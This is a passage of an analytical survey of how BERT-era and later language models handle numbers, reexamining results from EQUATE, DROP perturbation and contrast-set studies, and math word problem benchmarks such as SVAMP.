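In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set, MultiNLI, covers many subjects. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models trained on it could handle quantities.

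Three of EQUATE's five test sets use real text, taken from older inference tests, CNN news stories and Reddit headlines. The other two are synthetic. One, the "stress test", might pair the premise that a company employs 100 men with the hypothesis that it employs less than 700. The other, AwpNLI, turns arithmetic word problems into premise-hypothesis pairs. If Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake, the hypothesis that he has 18 left is true, and one with another number close to 18 is false.

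The table gives accuracy in per cent. The majority baseline is the accuracy from always choosing the most common label in each test set. GPT refers to OpenAI's first GPT model. Q-REAS is the researchers' hand-written program, which extracts quantities with their units and looks for an equation that connects them.

| Test set | Pairs | Majority baseline | BERT | GPT | Q-REAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
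| Older inference tests | 166 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 68.1 | 56.6 |
| News | 968 | 50.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 61.1 |
| Reddit | 250 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| Stress test | 7,500 | 33.3 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 63.3 |
| AwpNLI | 722 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 71.5 |

Averaged over the five sets, BERT scored 1.7 points above the baseline and GPT 5.8 points above it. The nine published models averaged slightly below the baseline. BERT's results varied widely by set. It was 22 points above the baseline on news, where the wording of a pair often reveals the answer, but near or below it on the two synthetic sets, where the numbers matter most.

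The majority baseline is also harder to beat than it sounds, since it uses the distribution of labels in the test set, which was not available to the models. BERT's 49.6% on the Reddit headlines is below the 58.4% baseline but well above the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. The synthetic sets don't have this problem because their labels are balanced.

Ravichander and colleagues then altered the numbers in the news set. They took pairs in which the hypothesis followed from the premise and changed a quantity in the hypothesis, so that a crash that killed 79 people now "took the lives of 80 people". GPT's accuracy fell from 72% to 51% on the 218 altered pairs, while Q-REAS's rose from 75% to 98%. GPT answered "neutral" in 43% of its errors, which suggests that the change had at least some effect. The remaining errors must have been "entailment", so GPT still accepted the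 false sentence in about 28% of the altered pairs. The researchers did not run this test on BERT.

*Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in the stress test. Its makers produced neutral pairs only by swapping the two sentences of an entailment pair, so a phrase like "less than 700" would normally appear in the premise of a neutral pair and in the hypothesis of the others. A model trained on such pairs could identify the neutral ones without using the numbers. Many premises also contain several numbers, which makes the altered sentence ambiguous. BERT hadn't trained on these pairs, so the shortcut can't have helped it here, but the flaw matters for any study that trains on the set.

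### "More than 70" and "75"

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, trained BERT on pairs of sentences that are identical except for a quantity, which can be exact or preceded by "more than" or "less than". They then varied the numbers.

Take the premise "The union has more than 70 members" and the hypothesis "The union has 75 members". The label depends on which numbers each sentence allows. If P is the set of numbers that the premise allows and H the set that the hypothesis allows, then

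- the pair is an entailment if P lies entirely inside H;
- it is a contradiction if P and H have no number in common;
- it is neutral otherwise.

Here P is 71, 72, 73 and so on, and H contains only 75. The union may have 75 members, but it may also have 90, so the pair is neutral. With the sentences the other way round, 75 is certainly more than 70, and the pair is an entailment. Other hypotheses for the same premise work out as follows:

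| Hypothesis | Numbers it allows | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 65 | contradiction |
| more than 65 | 66, 67, 68 … | entailment |
| more than 75 | 76, 77, 78 … | neutral |
| less than 75 | … 72, 73, 74 | neutral |
| less than 65 | … 62, 63, 64 | contradiction |

The phrases alone usually narrow the choice to two labels. "More than 70" followed by an exact number is either neutral or a contradiction, and a model has to know whether the number is larger than 70 to choose between them.

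Rozen and colleagues built 602,000 such pairs from 30 sentence patterns, using numbers from 2 to 999. Crowd workers supplied alternative wordings for the other parts of the sentences. BERT-base, trained only on MultiNLI, labelled 39.8% of a balanced sample correctly. It labelled 1.7% of the neutral pairs correctly, so it would almost certainly have mislabelled the union example.

BERT needed further training on about 10,000 of the new pairs to do reasonably well, and with 100,000 it was nearly perfect on sentence patterns it had not seen. This training lowered its MultiNLI score by up to 6.5 points.

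Under a method called inoculation, proposed earlier that year, a failure that extra examples repair is attributed to gaps in the original training data, and one that they don't repair is attributed to an inherent weakness in the model. Rozen and colleagues doubted that a repair on one set of data was enough to show this. They trained BERT on pairs with numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same range, on 60–79 and on 200–299, keeping the sentence patterns the same. It did well on the range it was trained on, but its accuracy on the other two was still below 70% after 20,000 examples and had levelled off. Results for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were much the same as for 200–299.

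Sentence structure mattered far less. BERT trained on short, simple sentences scored within about three points of BERT trained on complex ones, so the failure is specific to numbers. Splitting numbers into word pieces can't explain it either, at least for 60–79, because BERT has a single token for each of those numbers, as it does for 30–49.

### A rule, or a range of numbers

Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT mostly memorised specific pairs of numbers and the relation between them. This is easy to believe for the narrow range, 30 to 49, which has 20 numbers and therefore 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs. Each number can stand alone or follow "more than" or "less than", which makes 3 × 3 × 400 = 3,600 distinct problems. Each problem would have appeared more than five times on average in the 20,000 training examples.

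The score on the other ranges is also consistent with a model that learned the phrases but not the order of the new numbers. Two different exact numbers always contradict each other, and for the other eight combinations of phrases, which number is larger decides between two labels. A model that understood the phrases and guessed the order would score roughly 55% to 65%, depending on the mix of labels, so a score under 70% suggests the model knew little about which number is larger.

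But memorising pairs can't explain the near-perfect score on the wide range. The numbers from 2 to 999 form almost a million ordered pairs, which combine with the phrases to make about nine million problems. If the researchers drew the numbers fairly evenly, 100,000 examples would cover about 1% of these problems but include each number some 200 times. BERT could therefore have learned a position for each number and a general way of comparing positions.

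On this account, BERT learned a rule that works only for numbers whose positions the training has fixed. That would explain why it succeeded on new combinations within 2–999 but failed on 60–79 after training on 30–49. It would also fit the 2019 probes, which found the maximum of lists of numbers up to 150 but failed just above that. BERT's vectors do place the numbers from 1 to 9 in order, but apparently this doesn't give it enough information to extend the comparison to new ranges by itself.

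An experiment could separate these possibilities by leaving single numbers out of training. If BERT trained on 30–49 without 37 could still place 37 between 36 and 38, it would be using an order that its vectors already had. If it could not, even its rule would be a list of learned positions. Rozen and colleagues changed whole ranges instead of holding out single numbers within one. Their result is strong evidence that training on a narrow range doesn't teach BERT to compare numbers in general. It is weaker evidence for the inherent weakness they infer, because 20 numbers are very few to learn an order from.

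### Number words in four languages

The same question arises for numbers written as words, where a model has to combine the parts. "Three hundred and two" is larger than "ninety-eight" because "hundred" multiplies "three". Johnson, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested this with numbers up to 1,000 in English, Japanese, Danish and French. They used multilingual versions of BERT and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT with half as many layers) and the multilingual model XLM.

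They trained probes with one hidden layer on the frozen embeddings for two tasks. In the first, the probe judged whether a string of words was a valid number. "Five hundred" is valid, but "two hundred three and fifty" is not. In the second, it chose the larger of two valid numbers. Both tasks used bare numbers and numbers in sentences such as "There are seven hundred books in the library."

The probes recognised valid numbers better than chance in all four languages, and sometimes perfectly with DistilBERT. They mostly could not compare values with high accuracy. They scored at least as well on bare numbers as on numbers in sentences, and the researchers suggest that the surrounding words make the relevant information harder to find.

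The gap between the tasks is less surprising given how the researchers made the invalid numbers. They joined valid number words, or parts of them, at random, which gives strings such as "seventy-four six hundred and thirty-eight". A probe can detect the unusual word order without any information about value. Word order doesn't help it compare "five hundred" with "six hundred", though a longer number is sometimes a larger one. Success on the grammar task is therefore evidence that the embeddings reflect the usual order of number words, but not that they reflect the value of the combination.

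Johnson and colleagues had loosely expected the regularity of a language's number words to matter. Japanese writes 30 as "three ten", while French builds some numbers from twenties. But results were not consistently better in Japanese or worse in French, and the differences between models were more consistent than those between languages. BERT did worst, in French sometimes by more than 20 points. They attribute this to size, but DistilBERT is smaller and did better, so size can't be the whole reason.

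When the researchers trained the whole models on the tasks instead of freezing them, accuracy rose above 95% on both. This result is ambiguous in the same way as that of Rozen and colleagues. The test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so the models may have learned either how number words combine or a position for each number.

### The same task with newer models

In 2025, Mahendra and colleagues used sentence pairs to test 49 open models, from small BERT-type models trained on inference to large language models, some specialised in mathematics. They discarded EQUATE's stress test as flawed, corrected AwpNLI, and built a set of more than 28,000 pairs. The pairs test basic arithmetic, comparison ("20 m" against "less than 80 m") and recognising the same quantity in another form, such as "16" and "sixteen" or "40 mm" and "4 cm".

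The large models were clearly better only at arithmetic. On the other two skills, small models with further training on inference did about as well. Models specialised in mathematics beat their general counterparts at arithmetic, but not at comparing numbers or matching their forms. On most of the arithmetic and comparison tests, most models scored below 0.75, where 1 is perfect. They did fairly well on entailment pairs but had more trouble with contradiction and neutral pairs. In 2019, BERT had almost never chosen the neutral label correctly.

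## Reading comprehension on DROP: larger numbers, shuffled questions and missing passages

A sentence pair involves one comparison, but to answer a question about a whole paragraph, a system also has to find the relevant numbers among many others and decide what to do with them. *DROP* (2019), short for Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs, introduced the usual test of this for BERT-based systems. The dataset contains about 96,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, most of them on American football games, census results or wars. It excludes questions that an existing reading-comprehension model could already answer.

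Wallace and colleagues reprint a typical DROP paragraph about a game between the Texans and the Raiders, which mentions field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards and several touchdowns. One question asks for the length of the longest field goal (53 yards), and another asks who caught the longest touchdown (Chaz Schilens). An answer can be text from the passage or the question, a number, or a date. The metric is F1, but an answer with the wrong number gets zero.

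People score 96.4 on DROP, while BERT in its ordinary question-answering form scored 32.7. That low score is weak evidence of how well BERT handles numbers, because in this form BERT can only copy a piece of the passage. For example, it can't give the difference between the longest and shortest field goals, which is 32 yards, because the number 32 doesn't appear in the passage.

### A module that adds and subtracts

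The DROP paper introduced NAQANet, a question-answering model with a separate output branch for each of four types of answer: a piece of the passage, a piece of the question, a count from 0 to 9, and a sum or difference. Wallace and colleagues studied this model. Its arithmetic branch gives each number in the passage a coefficient of +1, −1 or 0 and adds up the results.

NAQANet takes GloVe vectors and the output of a character network as input, and doesn't contain BERT. Later systems put similar modules on top of BERT or RoBERTa. MTMSN, from *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019), used BERT-large and scored about 80. By 2021, NumNet+, which used RoBERTa-large, had reached 84.8.

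This branch can require little numeracy. Wallace and colleagues give the example "How many years after Superbowl XXXI did Superbowl XXXVII occur?" (2003 − 1997 = 6). The word "after" determines which year to subtract, so a careful reader could assign the coefficients even if both years were replaced with blank labels. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the system represents either year's value.

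Counting questions don't require magnitudes either, since the counting branch only selects one of ten classes. To find the longest field goal, however, the system has to compare the four distances, because nothing in the wording singles out 53.

Training on DROP can also reward the wrong calculation, because the training data includes the question, the passage and the final answer but not the steps. A passage with 18 numbers contains 153 pairs, and each pair has a sum and a difference, so pairs alone give 306 possible results. If the correct answer is 6, several of these results may equal it by accident.

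### Larger numbers

Wallace and colleagues therefore concentrated on questions that NAQANet should need magnitudes to answer. They used word templates to find comparisons, such as "Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay?", and superlatives, which ask for the longest, the shortest and so on. NAQANet scored 49.2 on the whole validation set but 67.7 on the 861 superlatives. It scored 89.0 on the 477 two-way comparisons, within seven points of people's overall score, and 49.8 on the 227 comparisons that offered no pair of options, such as "Which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards?" The researchers concluded that NAQANet had excellent numerical reasoning abilities.

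They then changed the numbers. For each paragraph they drew a random integer and added it to all the numbers, or multiplied all the numbers by it. Both changes keep the order, so the longest field goal stays the longest. They left the text alone and replaced only the vectors that the system receives for the numbers. If the factor is 20, NAQANet gets the vector for 1,060 where the text has 53, and it is right if it still points to that place. In separate tests, they replaced digits with number words. These are the F1 scores:

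| Change to the numbers in the passage | All questions | Superlatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| Add 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 64.1 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 40.4 |
| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 39.3 |
| Multiply by 11 to 100 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Write 0 to 20 as words | 45.5 | 63.8 |
| Write 21 to 100 as words | 41.9 | 46.1 |

The score of 64.1 after small additions is good evidence for numeracy within a limited range, because NAQANet still usually found the largest or smallest number after every number in the passage had changed. The score of 32.0 may be close to guessing. A random choice among the four field goals in the Texans game would be right 25% of the time, and guessing would do better in the many games with fewer field goals.

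Superlatives make up only 9% of the questions, so the drop in their score explains about three of the ten points lost overall. By subtraction, the score on the other questions fell from 47.4 to 39.5, although many of them are sums, differences and counts that shouldn't require knowing the numbers' magnitudes. NAQANet may also use a number's typical size to recognise what it refers to. A field goal of 1,060 yards is unlike any in the training data, so the system may fail to recognise it as a field goal even before comparing distances.

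The word vectors probably contributed too. Wallace and colleagues trained a probe to find the largest number in a list, then tested it on numbers outside its training range. On numbers from 151 to 200, the probe scored 0.25 with NAQANet's full embeddings, barely above guessing, and 0.48 with only the character network's part of the embedding.

### Training on altered passages

Training on more varied numbers recovered much of the lost performance. Wallace and colleagues added a second copy of every superlative and comparison question in the training set, with the passage's numbers multiplied by an integer from 1 to 10 and then increased by an integer from 0 to 20. They tested the retrained model on passages with larger changes, where the numbers were multiplied by 11 to 20 and then increased by 21 to 40.

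| Training | Superlatives, original | Superlatives, larger | Comparisons, original | Comparisons, larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original passages | 67.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 73.0 |
| With altered copies | 70.9 | 62.4 | 77.7 | 76.8 |

The score on superlatives with larger numbers nearly doubled, but only part of that gain is extrapolation. In the test, a 20-yard field goal becomes a number between 241 and 440. In the altered training copies, a 50-yard field goal becomes anything from 50 to 520, so the system had trained on many numbers of the tested size. Wallace and colleagues describe the method as turning extrapolation into interpolation. Similarly, Rozen and colleagues found that BERT compared numbers well only in the range it had trained on.

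In the same table, larger numbers lowered the original NAQANet's score by 35 points on superlatives but only 3 on comparisons. This is odd, because if the model answered both kinds of question by comparing magnitudes, both scores should have fallen sharply.

### Larger numbers in BERT-based systems

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Have You Seen That Number?*, ran a similar test on stronger systems. They used software to find quantities, plain counts and sums of money in the passages, and then multiplied these by 10 or 100, along with the numbers in the questions and answers. They left out dates, times, percentages and ordinals because multiplying them makes no sense. Their table gives the share of answers that match exactly, in per cent:

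| System | Original | Times 10 | Times 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAQANet | 46.2 | 30.2 | 23.0 |
| NumNet | 64.9 | 39.8 | 27.6 |
| NumNet+ with RoBERTa | 81.1 | 55.4 | 55.0 |
| GenBERT | 68.8 | 45.4 | 42.8 |

Kim and colleagues also tried adding 10 or 100 to every number, but those scores are unreliable. Multiplication carries over to sums and differences, since 100a − 100b = 100(a − b), while addition doesn't. The difference between field goals of 53 and 24 yards is 29, and it is still 29 when both are 100 yards longer. The researchers added 100 to the recorded answer as well, which makes it 129, so a system that subtracted correctly would lose the point. (For answers from 0 to 9 they accepted the old number too.)

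Multiplying the numbers by 100 leaves the correct coefficients unchanged, and the fixed formula produces the right result at any size. NumNet+ lost 26 points, but faulty arithmetic can't have caused the added errors on questions that its arithmetic module handles. On those questions, it must have chosen the wrong numbers or the wrong type of answer. NumNet and NumNet+ also use a graph that encodes which numbers are larger, and the multiplication doesn't change that order. GenBERT, a version of BERT-base with additional training on synthetic arithmetic, has no fixed formula and writes out the answer itself, and it also lost 26 points.

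### Shuffled and shortened questions

Whereas these tests change the passage, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, damaged the question, and later removed the passage, to see how much each system needed them. They tested the systems from DROP's leaderboard whose code or trained weights were public. NAQANet, MTMSN, TASE and NumNet+ have separate modules for different types of answer. NeRd writes a short program that computes the answer, and GenBERT generates it directly.

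They took 5,850 questions with numeric answers and 998 comparison questions from the validation set, identifying the comparison questions by a comparative adjective or adverb. They evaluated the systems against only the main annotator's answer, so the scores are a little lower than on the leaderboard.

In the shuffled versions, they cut each question into groups of three words, pairs or single words and put these in random order. One question asks how many years a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100. With single words shuffled, it begins "10000 for from years to decrease it population". In the shortened versions, the systems received only the first five, three or two words of the question. The last of these leaves "How many" in this example. These are the F1 scores:

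| System | Text encoder | Original | Shuffled threes | Shuffled pairs | Shuffled words | First 5 words | First 3 | First 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAQANet | GloVe | 45.7 | 41.9 | 39.1 | 37.2 | 19.5 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| MTMSN | BERT-large | 78.0 | 72.9 | 66.9 | 50.0 | 22.8 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| NeRd | BERT-large | 79.0 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 25.7 | 15.4 | 8.7 |
| GenBERT | BERT-base | 73.3 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 55.8 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
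| TASE | RoBERTa-large | 79.2 | 71.8 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| NumNet+ | RoBERTa-large | 79.8 | 73.8 | 65.5 | 45.6 | 22.5 | 11.7 | 4.3 |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues expected the systems' scores to fall towards chance on shuffled questions. They estimated chance at about 2% by picking random differences or common answers. The systems scored far above that, and the researchers treat this as a sign that the systems do not understand the questions.

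That conclusion goes further than the shuffling test allows. A person could probably work out what the scrambled population question asks, because it still contains "years", "population", "decrease" and both figures. If people can answer the shuffled questions, a system that also answers them correctly hasn't failed, and if people can't, the questions are invalid by Jia and Liang's standard. The researchers didn't test people on them. The scores do show that word order contributes less than one might think, especially to NeRd and NAQANet. That is evidence about how the systems read, but hardly any about whether they use the numbers' values.

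The shortened questions are better evidence, because "How many years did it?" can only be answered by guessing. Still, the BERT- and RoBERTa-based systems kept between a quarter and a third of their original scores when they saw only five words of each question. Part of this comes from common answers, as the five most frequent answers in DROP cover almost 20% of the data. When NeRd saw only two words, it matched the recorded answer for 17.8% of the questions with one of the ten most common answers and 4.2% of the others.

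With only five words of each question, NeRd still correctly answered 22.2% of those with less common answers. Such guesses are probably easier when the passage has few numbers. A passage with 12 numbers has 132 possible sums and differences of pairs, compared with 552 for a passage with 24. MTMSN scored 30.3 on five-word questions when the passage had at most 12 numbers and 16.7 when it had more than 23. Since a random pair gives the right difference only 1.8% of the time, the systems must also have learned which calculations DROP's questions usually call for. Some questions also keep most of their meaning in five words, such as "How long was the shortest touchdown pass?", which loses only the kind of play.

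### Questions without their passages

Al-Negheimish and colleagues then kept the questions whole and replaced the passages with random ones from the same set, with a dummy passage consisting of "This is a sentence.", or with one fixed passage from DROP's hidden test set. These replacements contain the information needed to answer the question only by accident. F1 fell to between 8 and 17, and most of the remaining correct answers were to comparison questions.

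The next table shows how many of the 998 comparison questions each system answered correctly with the real passage, and what percentage of those it still answered correctly with the others. (MTMSN failed to run on the dummy passage.)

| System | Correct with real passage | Random passage | Dummy passage | Fixed passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAQANet | 635 | 97.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56.2 | – | 58.2 |
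| NeRd | 758 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| GenBERT | 704 | 56.7 | 24.9 | 36.9 |
| TASE | 829 | 63.1 | 59.8 | 55.6 |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22.2 | 16.5 | 27.5 |

The researchers conclude from these figures that the systems answer many comparison questions without the relevant text. For most of the systems, this conclusion needs to be corrected for guessing, because many of the questions name two options and ask which is larger, smaller or later. A system that reads the real passage perfectly and guesses at random when the passage is useless would keep 50% of its correct answers, so MTMSN's 56% and 58% are weak evidence that it can answer without the text.

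The correction can be made roughly. Suppose that a system takes a share g of its correct answers from the question alone, so that they survive any change of passage, and that it guesses between the two options for the rest. The surviving share s is then

s = g + (1 − g)/2, which gives g = 2s − 1

This puts g at 12% to 16% for MTMSN, 11% to 26% for TASE, about 44% for NeRd, and 90% to 96% for NAQANet. These are probably underestimates, because some of the 998 questions have more than two possible answers and are harder to guess.

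For NumNet+, and for GenBERT on the dummy and fixed passages, fewer than half of the answers survived, so the formula gives a negative share. These systems can't simply have guessed between the two options. They may have output something else, such as a number or a piece of the irrelevant passage. Their scores at least suggest that the passage strongly influenced their answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that NumNet+ depends on the passage more because its graph is built from the passage's numbers.

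A correct answer without the passage doesn't always indicate a fault in the system. One question asks whether households or people are the larger group. Every household contains at least one person, so a human reader wouldn't need the census figures either, which makes the question a poor test of numerical reasoning.

### Were NAQANet's comparisons numeracy?

NAQANet kept 95% to 98% of its correct comparison answers without the passage, which is too many to be explained by guessing. It answered nearly all of these questions from their wording alone, using whatever patterns it had learned about which option tends to be right.

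This undermines the earlier interpretation of NAQANet's score of 89.0 on two-way comparisons. Wallace and colleagues used templates to select 477 two-way questions, while Al-Negheimish and colleagues selected 998 questions by grammar, including some that are not two-way. NAQANet got 86% of the 477 exactly right (about 410 questions), but only 64% of the 998.

The sets probably overlap heavily, though, because both come from the same validation questions. If all 410 were among the 635 that NAQANet got right in the later study, it would still get at least 378 of them (92%) right with the worst of the three replacement passages, where it lost 32 correct answers. This is only an estimate, because the two studies may have used differently trained copies of NAQANet. Changing the numbers doesn't hurt a system that doesn't consult them, which also explains why larger numbers barely affected the comparison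 questions in the 2019 tests.

On superlative questions, by contrast, NAQANet's score held up when all the numbers shifted slightly and collapsed when they left the familiar range, so the model was using the numbers. The 2019 conclusion that it had learned some numeracy from question-answer pairs still holds for superlatives within the training range, but the model's most impressive score should not count as evidence for that conclusion.

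None of this applies directly to BERT, because NAQANet uses GloVe. Among the systems built on BERT, NeRd got the largest share of its comparison answers from the questions alone, while MTMSN got few that way, though both used BERT-large. The difference must therefore come from what their designers added to BERT or how they trained it.

### Small edits that change the answer

Removing a passage shows that a system can do without it, but leaves no correct answer to find. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made edits that kept the questions answerable. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test item, usually with a different correct answer. People who know the dataset well write these versions by hand, without checking them against a model, so that the edits don't target one system's weaknesses.

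The researchers wanted to break three regularities in DROP: the most common answer to "How many…?" is 2, questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph, and many questions need only one step. They added steps to questions, especially those about census results and wars. They also reversed parts of the questions' meaning, for instance by changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier". For questions about which of two events came first, they changed the order of the events in the question or the passage, or swapped the dates.

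The study includes 947 edited DROP items in 623 sets. MTMSN's F1 fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items, the largest decline among the study's ten datasets. It scored 67.5 on items with added steps and 47.3 on those with reordered events. If most of the reordered items offer two events to choose from, 47.3 is no better than guessing. A system that relies partly on the order in which events appear could be expected to score this way, but the result doesn't prove that MTMSN relied on it.

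MTMSN got every item right, including the original, in 39.0% of the sets. This figure, called consistency, adds little information beyond the drop in F1, although it looks worse. With about one and a half edited items per set, a system that made errors independently at these rates would get roughly a third of the sets completely right.

Harder questions could also explain part of the fall. Gardner and colleagues did not test people on the edited DROP questions, but human scores dropped by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited versions of four other datasets. An added reasoning step makes a question harder for people too, but reversing two dates does not, so the result on reordered events is more damaging to the models. *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* later applied automatic edits to DROP and other question sets.

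### DROP today

DROP is now easy for large language models. The directory There's An AI For That marked it "Saturated" in a 2026 listing, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. Researchers now find it more useful for checking whether models make simple mistakes.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, drew 250 DROP questions at random, gave them to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 41 as ambiguous or faulty and corrected the recorded answers of 6 others, which left 209 questions. Across the 24 models they tested, these faults caused 77% of the errors on the original questions.

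On the cleaned questions, the 24 models made 6.6 errors on average, about 3% of the questions. OpenAI's o1 made none at its highest setting, GPT-4o made 3 or 4 depending on the version, and Mistral Small made the most, 25. The models date from January 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The cleaning may have raised the scores a little, because the researchers looked for faults only in questions that some model had missed.

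Near-perfect scores show that current models can answer DROP's questions, but not how they do it. Vendrow and colleagues did not repeat the tests with missing passages. DROP's training and validation questions have been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Questions from the contrast sets or with enlarged numbers would be harder to answer from memory.

One of the remaining errors resembles MTMSN's trouble with the order of events. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that some models failed on questions such as "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" They generated more questions of this form, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got over 85% of them wrong, much worse than guessing. In the Azov example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that the blockade came before the treaty, but still answered with the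 blockade.

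## Word problems with altered numbers

The answer to a school word problem is nearly always a number that the solver has to work out, whereas the answer to a DROP question is often a name or a date from the passage. Word problems are also short, so researchers can change a single number, word or sentence and still know the correct answer.

The solvers that used BERT-style embeddings in 2021 generated an expression such as 8 − 3, and an ordinary program evaluated it. As with NAQANet's arithmetic branch, a correct result shows only that the network chose the right numbers and operation.

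### Problems without their questions

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, examined two collections of English math word problems for the early school years, MAWPS (2,373 problems) and ASDiv-A (1,218). The best solver they tested, Graph2Tree, encodes a problem as a graph and builds the equation as a tree. With RoBERTa embeddings as input, it solved 88.7% of MAWPS and 82.2% of ASDiv-A.

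They then deleted the question from every test problem but left the training problems unchanged. A test problem might then contain only the facts that Jack had 8 pens and Mary 5, and that Jack gave Mary 3. The solver Graph2Tree still gave the recorded answer to 77.7% of the MAWPS problems and 64.4% of the ASDiv-A problems. Always choosing the most common form of equation would have scored 17.7% and 21.2%.

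People would probably do well on this test too. When a story says that Jack has 142 pencils and gives 31 to Dorothy, a reader can easily guess that the question is how many he has left. The high scores therefore show a weakness in the datasets at least as much as one in the solvers. Graph2Tree did use the questions, since restoring them allowed it to solve 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems it had missed without them.

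In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues built a solver that ignores word order, and it still solved 77.9% of MAWPS and 51.2% of ASDiv-A. It usually based its equation on a single word. Given 3 letters for "every" house and 8 houses, it correctly wrote 3 × 8. When the problem gave 24 letters in all and asked for the number of houses, it wrote 3 × 24 instead of 24 ÷ 3. Patel and colleagues claim only that the datasets let such a solver succeed, not that other solvers work this way.

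### SVAMP

Patel et al. (2021) built a harder test, SVAMP, from 100 problems in ASDiv-A. To cover different kinds of problem, they grouped ASDiv-A's problems by RoBERTa sentence embedding and took the most central one from each group. They then rewrote the chosen problems by hand using nine kinds of change, sometimes combining several.

Some rewrites keep the story and change the question. If Allan brought two balloons and Jake four, the question changes from how many there were in all to how many more Jake brought. Other rewrites change the facts. In one example, Dorothy rather than Jack starts with 142 pencils before Jack gives her 31, so the equation becomes 142 + 31. The remaining rewrites, such as reversing the order of two phrases or mentioning 50 pencils that Dorothy already had, should not change the answer. Patel and colleagues discarded problems that needed more than two operations,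 which left 1,000, and an outside volunteer checked them all.

SVAMP mostly changes the words around the numbers. Graph2Tree, trained on MAWPS and ASDiv-A together, solved 43.8% of its problems. The solver that doesn't use word order solved 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% from always choosing the most common equation form.

With the questions removed, Graph2Tree scored 30.8% on SVAMP and 64.4% on ASDiv-A. Patel and colleagues conclude from this gap that SVAMP depends more on its questions. Their comparison overstates the difference, because Graph2Tree also did much worse on SVAMP with the questions included. Without them, it kept 70% of its full score on SVAMP and 78% on ASDiv-A.

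Graph2Tree was much less accurate on problems with three numbers than on those with two, solving 25.4% versus 78.3% on SVAMP and 59.0% versus 93.3% on ASDiv-A. Two numbers allow only six single-operation equations: one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients. Three numbers allow 18, plus equations with two operations, and the solver also has to work out whether the problem needs all three.

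Patel and colleagues report how the best solver's accuracy changes when they leave out one kind of rewrite, and its accuracy on that kind can be calculated by subtraction. It solved about 26% of the problems with an irrelevant fact, 28% of those with a changed question, and 74% of those that swapped the known and unknown quantities. The researchers explain that the swapped problems closely resemble ordinary ASDiv-A problems, whose wording was familiar to the solver.

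Training on SVAMP problems as well, and testing on new ones from different seeds, raised the best score to about 65%.

### Eight edits and T5's errors

SVAMP shows that solvers fail when the wording changes, but not which skill they lack. *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* introduced a framework called DNC, short for Diagnosing Numerical Capabilities, to separate four of them. A solver has to detect numbers in different notations, understand their values, select the right ones and choose the right operation. The framework has two edits for each skill. These are examples in which T5 wrote a correct equation for the original problem and a wrong one for the edited version:

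| Skill | Edit | Change to the problem | T5's equation | Correct equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting numbers | Language | 192 and 4 written as words | 92 / 4 | 192 / 4 |
| Detecting numbers | Type | 105 and 698 become 105.0 and 698.0 | 105 + 688 | 105 + 698 |
| Understanding values | Noise | $20, $8 and $3 become $20.2, $8.5 and $3.5 | 208.52 − 3.5 | 20.2 − 8.5 − 3.5 |
| Understanding values | Distribution | $16 and $8 become $1281 and $478 | 1215 − 878 | 1281 − 478 |
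| Selecting numbers | Verbosity | "6" becomes "6 (not 30)" and "8" becomes "8 (not 119)" | 8 × 119 | 6 × 8 |
| Selecting numbers | Extra | A new sentence mentions that Frank had $16 | 16 + 12 | 12 + 4 |
| Choosing the operation | Logic | The question asks for the difference, not the total | 8 + 2 | 8 − 2 |
| Choosing the operation | Order | The two facts change places | 81 − 126 | 126 − 81 |

The first four errors are mostly copying errors. T5 used the right operations, dividing 192 by 4 and subtracting 478 from 1281, but it got digits wrong when writing the numbers. It processes numbers in pieces, so it can drop or change a piece when copying. The Noise and Distribution edits are meant to test whether a system understands values, but a system that writes equations can copy the string "1281" without using its value.

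### The drops, and training on edited problems

The researchers tested each system on edited problems after ordinary training, and again after training on problems with the same kind of edit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ASDiv-A. On the unedited problems, T5 scored 73.0 and Graph2Tree 68.6. (The automatic method could not produce Logic edits for training.)

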